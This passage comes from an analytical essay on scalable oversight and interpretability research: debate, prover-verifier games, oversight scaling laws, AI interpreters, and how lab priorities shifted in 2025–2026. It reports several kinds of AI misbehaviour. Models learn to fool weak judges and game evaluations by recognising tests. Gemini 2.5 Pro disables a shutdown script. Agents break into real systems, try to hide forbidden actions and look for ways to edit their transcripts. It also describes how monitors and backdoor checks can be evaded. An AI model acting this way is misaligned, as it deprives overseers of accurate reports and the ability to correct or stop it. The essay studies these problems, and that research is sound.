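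Replacing the human judges with models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model deliberated, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Automating judging with many copies of one model may therefore make the panel more likely to choose the wrong answer.

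Elasky and colleagues tested debate by having one model propose a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, another criticise it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism brought no measurable improvement. A more discerning critic and a judge that checks its claims seem to predict when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A developer could still test for both conditions before relying on debate.

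### Training against a judge that can be fooled

A judge that does well in an experiment may do much worse once a model is trained to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down.

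With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The stability is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without ground truth a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training in time.

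The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but also kept some useful objections short. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They could see the problem and test the fix because the mathematics problems had known answers.

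### How far behind can an overseer be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds as the gap between overseer and model grows. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent trying to get past one. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

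$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, about 9% when it is 400 points behind, and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

These ratings are specific to the game, so Engels and colleagues also measured how they change with general capability. As the measure of general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that a model's rating at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further capability no longer helps. If overseers' ratings rise faster than their opponents', oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

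They also considered passing oversight up a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Four checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only about 66% of the time. Using the best number of steps for each game, they estimated the overall chance of success when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general capability:

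| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's apparent lead is large partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. More promisingly, debate judges improved with general capability, while debaters hardly got better at winning. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from capability than overseers did because stronger models more often produced backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

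The exact percentages have little value as forecasts, since the models were deceptive only because their prompts told them to be, and an AI narrator decided who won the wargames. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment is a more realistic test of how the gap matters. When they made the judge weaker still, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. They tried only a few judges, so it is unclear how far extra rounds can compensate for a weaker judge.

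Developers don't seem to depend on these methods yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading laboratory using such an oversight protocol in production.

### Answers written to be checked

Overseers can also train the model to write answers that a weaker overseer can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model to play two roles. The larger model earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the verifier trained on the latest solutions from both roles and became harder to fool.

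People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the model had trained only against the small verifier. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky ones, so the same training made the model better at misleading people.

The helpful solutions were less often correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the checkable model got about 60% of the problems right, against 80% for one trained only to be correct. A company that chose the checkable model would get about a quarter fewer correct answers.

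Kim and Lee propose having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution to be easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver's solutions were right 57.0% of the time and the translated versions 56.9%. A single model trained in a way similar to Kirchner and colleagues' method was right 22.3% of the time. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

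A translation counts as faithful here if its answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver got there. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but not for an auditor who wants the model's actual reasons. Both experiments also used known answers to decide which solutions were correct, so developers would have to hope that models still write checkable solutions on harder problems.

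### AI systems as interpreters

Friedl and colleagues' result about behaviour doesn't rule out looking inside the model, but people may not understand what they find there. Hubinger replied to Olah's curve that an overseer with capable AI assistance might understand it. AI agents already do some of this work, including in the audit game with the 47 hidden habits. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research direction and propose guardrails for it.

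Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests combining interpretability with debate, so each debater could use interpretability tools to argue that its opponent is lying. But it also warns that training against interpretability methods makes those methods untrustworthy for later checks.

An overseer who uses an AI interpreter has to trust the interpreter's account of the model instead of the model's own. A person who can't read activations can't easily tell an accurate report from an invented one. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* that AI agents can write explanations of a model's features that score about as well as standard ones and still mislead the overseer. An interpreter can also mislead without intending to. As in the diamond problem, if developers train the interpreter on people's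 ratings of its reports, it may score higher by reporting whatever people find plausible than by reporting accurately.

Overseers can test an interpreter on models with planted aims, where somebody knows the answer. They can also check its predictions. Suppose it reports that a certain group of activations makes a bank's model refuse loans. An engineer can switch those activations off and see whether the refusals stop, without understanding what the activations represent. Checking predictions exposes false claims but not omissions, since an interpreter could make 50 correct predictions and never mention a hidden aim.

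Using several interpreters helps only if they make different mistakes, and copies of one model may all miss the same hidden aims. An older, weaker interpreter is easier for people to test thoroughly, but it may lack the concepts the stronger model uses. A copy of the stronger model has those concepts but may share any aim the model is hiding.

### Proofs and long-term plans

How much this matters depends on the task. Formal proofs are easy to check, so mathematicians can accept one from a model they don't trust, once someone has read what it claims to prove and what it assumes. Other tasks allow partial checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's claim only because it has passed checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one in two and the checks are independent, a false claim has about a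 one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

Software is harder to check than a proof because tests cover only some of what a program can do. In Engels and colleagues' game, a backdoored program had to pass all the original tests to count as a successful attack, so someone who ran only those tests would have approved every successful attack.

Long-term advice is much harder to check. Suppose a government asks a model how to reform pensions over the next 30 years. Officials can check the population figures and the arithmetic, and a debate might reveal that one side has misquoted a study, but they can't check whether the plan will work better than the alternatives. Even in 30 years, they will have seen the results of only one plan. Kenton and colleagues say that debate is needed most for tasks without ground truth, such as open-ended research and difficult value judgements. But they tested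 it on mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues call its usefulness in less checkable fields a hypothesis.

The officials could ask for a plan that makes predictions for the first two years and that they can reverse if those predictions fail. This would catch an honest model that was wrong about the economy. It would be less useful against a deceptive model, which could get the early predictions right and delay the damage until later. It would also rule out any plan whose benefits take 20 years to appear, even if that plan was the best one. The officials would then be accepting a worse plan because they could check it, which is a version of the legibility tax.

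## Have research priorities moved the way the theory predicted?

In 2017, Selvaraju and colleagues expected the purpose of transparency to become teaching people once AI was significantly stronger than them. If the field had followed this prediction, interpretability researchers would have given learning from models a higher priority as models overtook people at more tasks. Their published agendas don't show this. Teaching came last in Olah's 2019 ranking, and the agendas of 2025 and 2026 put catching and explaining misbehaviour first.

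### Olah's order in 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four uses of interpretability in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers would check what a model had learned before releasing it and start again if they found something dangerous. This works as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools, so Olah's top priority was closer to debugging than to detecting deception.

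Deliberate design comes second. Developers would improve models by understanding why they work, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores best. Olah also hoped this would make people more alarmed when they don't understand a model. People who have seen engineers analyse a bridge would notice if nobody had analysed a bigger one, whereas people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not know what to worry about. He accepted that better understanding would probably speed up AI progress too, but bet that the benefits would outweigh this.

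The third use is feedback on a model's process, so that training rewards it for reaching the right answer for the right reasons. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model trained this way might learn to look good in the researchers' tools. Auditors now keep their probes out of training for the same reason.

Olah put microscope AI last because he doubted it could compete with agents, not because he doubted that people could learn from models. The language models of 2019 were far worse than people at most tasks, so learning from models was already at the bottom of his list before they were strong enough for people to learn much from them.

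### Twenty reasons and a sceptic

In 2022, Neel Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which listed twenty ways the research might make advanced AI safer. They included auditing models for deception, microscope AI and helping regulators. A year later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through the list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* and rejected most of it.

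Segerie's most practical objection was that for almost any job on the list, another method would probably work better. He thought that auditing a model for deception by looking inside it was out of reach. He also worried that interpretability could do harm by speeding up AI progress, and that it was attracting too many junior researchers who might have worked on other safety problems. He argued that even a complete solution would leave people in danger, since someone could still misuse a model that everybody understands.

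The last point is true but minor, because no single line of safety research removes every danger. The first point is the serious one, and researchers can test it by trying interpretability and simpler methods on the same problem.

### A brain scan by 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more hopeful in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he proposed a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and flaws that let users get around safeguards. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

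His main reason was how capable AI might soon become. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and found it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Testing behaviour wouldn't be enough, because asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

Amodei was optimistic because of recent results. When a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers could follow some of its steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". They had also found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

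His dates didn't fit together well either. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but the geniuses might arrive years earlier. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use to improve interpretability.

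### What Google DeepMind stopped doing

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had also hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), published that December, explains why the team gave up that goal during the year. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of thought and agents in complicated environments. Meanwhile, more capable models had made it possible to study questions that had previously been theoretical.

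The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that researchers can attempt on today's models. One example is finding a hidden goal that someone has planted in a model. The researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and build something more complicated only if those fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says this approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model through its inner parts and how they interact.

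The leading example came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team recorded its activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted some of the difference while the model took the tests:

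$$h' = h-\alpha\,(h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}})$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations during the test, $h'$ is the altered version and $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference to subtract. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are 5 and 2 on the test prompt and 1 and 2 on the other prompt, so the differences are 4 and 0. If the activations during an audit are 6 and 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the altered ones are 4 and 3.

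With the subtraction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Its true rate could be higher, because the method removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because changing a model's activations can disturb its behaviour in other ways. But Anthropic learned that the 0% was misleading, and it needed the model's activations to learn this. This is a good reply to Segerie, although the method is so simple that it does little to vindicate reverse-engineering. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave the same week, that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to this result.

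His team's experience with sparse autoencoders was similar. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and for the first half of the year judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features. The researchers improved that score without learning much about whether the tool was useful. They then tried practical tasks. Classifiers built on the features mostly didn't work better on unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's prediction, and the features were poor at making models forget things. Simple probes and steering, the kind of subtraction used on Sonnet 4.5, did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Autoencoders were still good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but the team decided that this didn't justify how much effort the field was putting into them.

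Another of the team's cases supports Segerie. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

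### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist based the case for monitoring on models' capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls realising in 2023 that people alive today would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's main bet for supervising such machines had been to read their chains of thought without training directly on them. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026) reports that Pachocki now thinks this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and partly because that reasoning increasingly blends with conversation, which OpenAI does have to supervise.

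Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His proposals go well beyond research. Mowshowitz's commentary, also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), lists international coordination and formal safety standards among them. These accounts do not include what people might learn from a smarter machine among the priorities.

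Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities on 3 December. Its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these combine to produce behaviour. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It wants to catch misaligned thinking that models don't put into words, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises, but no longer expects to reach that understanding through one complete description of the mechanism.

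The reasons are greater capability and recent incidents. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the first break-ins, identified two alignment problems behind them: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Knowing that a model reasons this way doesn't explain how training produced the habit, which a developer would need to know to prevent it.

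Results also influenced the choice. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. But the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It said so four weeks before the start of 2027, the year by which Amodei wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably. A tool could detect most problems and still miss too many to be the main safeguard, but the statement is hard to read as a sign that Anthropic has met its target.

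### Why isn't teaching first?

Rising capability is part of the explanation. Amodei, Pachocki and Lindsey all cite it, and it changed what researchers mean by an audit. Olah wanted to find out whether a model had learned the wrong thing by accident, and assumed it wasn't working against the tools. Lindsey's team looks for misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down. One would expect this move from debugging towards detecting deception as models become able to mislead people. But rising capability can't explain why checking models ranks above learning from them, because Olah already ranked them that way in 2019.

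The break-ins of 2026 can't explain much of the change either. Google DeepMind's team had changed direction before the end of 2025. Lindsey says Anthropic's change took place over the past year, so it probably began before the company disclosed its incidents in July. The incidents gave Anthropic a stronger reason to continue, and created demand for investigations where there had been little before.

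They are also a weaker argument for looking inside models than they seem. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's 51-page one for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. He also cites OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This mainly supports running the monitors. Henry supports that but thinks it can't replace reading what the model computes, especially since the agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts. The argument for reading the computation gets stronger as models write down less of their reasoning.

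Disappointment with reverse-engineering explains why both teams gave up complete understanding as their main goal, but not what they replaced it with. Either team could instead have looked for useful ideas in chess or protein models, where a partial explanation may be enough to teach people something.

The best explanation for the absence of teaching is who wrote the agendas. Nanda's team chooses its projects by asking what would help advanced AI go well, and Lindsey's by asking what will help with safety soon. Those questions lead almost automatically to auditing and monitoring. The two teams' changes of direction are also weaker evidence than they would be from unconnected groups, because their conclusions aren't independent. Lindsey's work supplied Nanda's leading example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post. Both also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*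 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from safety organisations such as Apollo Research and METR.

People who use interpretability for science seem to have different priorities. Amodei mentions models that predict DNA and protein sequences well but give biologists little insight, because the patterns the models rely on are hard to understand. He cites early papers suggesting that interpretability can help. A biologist has no reason to suspect a protein model of lying about its aims, and studies it because it has found something people haven't. The chess researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters had the same motive. There is also some commercial interest, since the interpretability company Goodfire offers products for the life sciences as well as for language models.

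A few examples can't establish what scientists in general want, but they suggest that the three-stage claim may hold for a specialised model whose user wants to understand the subject, and fail for a general-purpose agent that can act on its own. Amodei's essay also includes a third set of priorities, which are legal and commercial. He notes that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain, and says Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. A bank's lawyers would probably care more about accountability than about teaching or detecting deception.

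Agents have also made extraction less necessary in some fields. In 2026, mathematicians got computer-checked proofs of long-open conjectures without examining the internals of the models that wrote them. Many users want an answer more than the understanding behind it, and an agent can give them that answer. In 2019, Olah expected agents to compete with extraction in this way.

Debugging has remained a goal. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes first among the things that people overseeing an AI system may need to detect, ahead of more sinister problems.

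### Is complete understanding still worth pursuing?

Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is more cautious. It allows that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and that some of the field should continue with curiosity-driven research, though its authors disagree about how much. They argue that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, and recommend checking after about two weeks whether a new direction is making progress.

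One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's work would be good for, least of all before they had done it. A researcher who has to show a practical benefit within weeks may never start on a theory that takes ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risk from AI substantially. We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, but people also spent decades on alchemy without success. Even so, two weeks is a short time in which to judge whether a line of research will succeed.

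*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains more specifically that interpretability methods take a lot of resources and, under the new standard, have to beat black-box methods that don't. Researchers then keep working on the methods that win this comparison, which may not be the ones that explain the model. The critic also faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the text may describe thoughts that the model never had.

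The critic is right that winning a comparison isn't the same as understanding. Nanda's team gives a good example of the danger: a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. But researchers pursuing understanding still need a way to tell whether they have it, and the team's year with sparse autoencoders shows how easily they can improve a number that means very little. Practical tasks can also test understanding. For example, predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour tests whether someone has understood its cause.

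The strongest new case for ambitious interpretability research comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata concluded that superposition, in which unrelated concepts share the same neurons, was mostly the wrong explanation for confusing neurons. He thinks many of them started with one meaning and picked up related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, much of the disappointment at Google DeepMind was with tools built to solve a problem the models mostly didn't have, and large numbers of AI agents could now study the neurons directly. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write descriptions of neurons and test them.

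Shone and Dunlap found further support ten days before Lindsey's announcement. In the language models they studied, a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still interpret them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

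None of this answers Nanda's objection that an auditor who understands 99% of a model can't rule out deception in the rest. Cammarata roughly estimates that 2–4% of neurons' positive and negative sides in one large model are not yet understood. A network with a million neurons has two million sides, so 40,000 to 80,000 would be unexplained at that rate. Even an auditor who knew what every neuron does would not know from that alone what a million of them do together over a three-day task.

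The two camps could settle part of their disagreement with an experiment that both should accept. AI agents have already used natural language autoencoders to play the audit game with 47 planted habits. Other agents could play the same game using Cammarata's descriptions of the model's neurons. If they won much more often, that would be the kind of evidence Google DeepMind's team asks for. The team says it objects to complicated methods that lose to simple ones and would welcome an ambitious method that worked.
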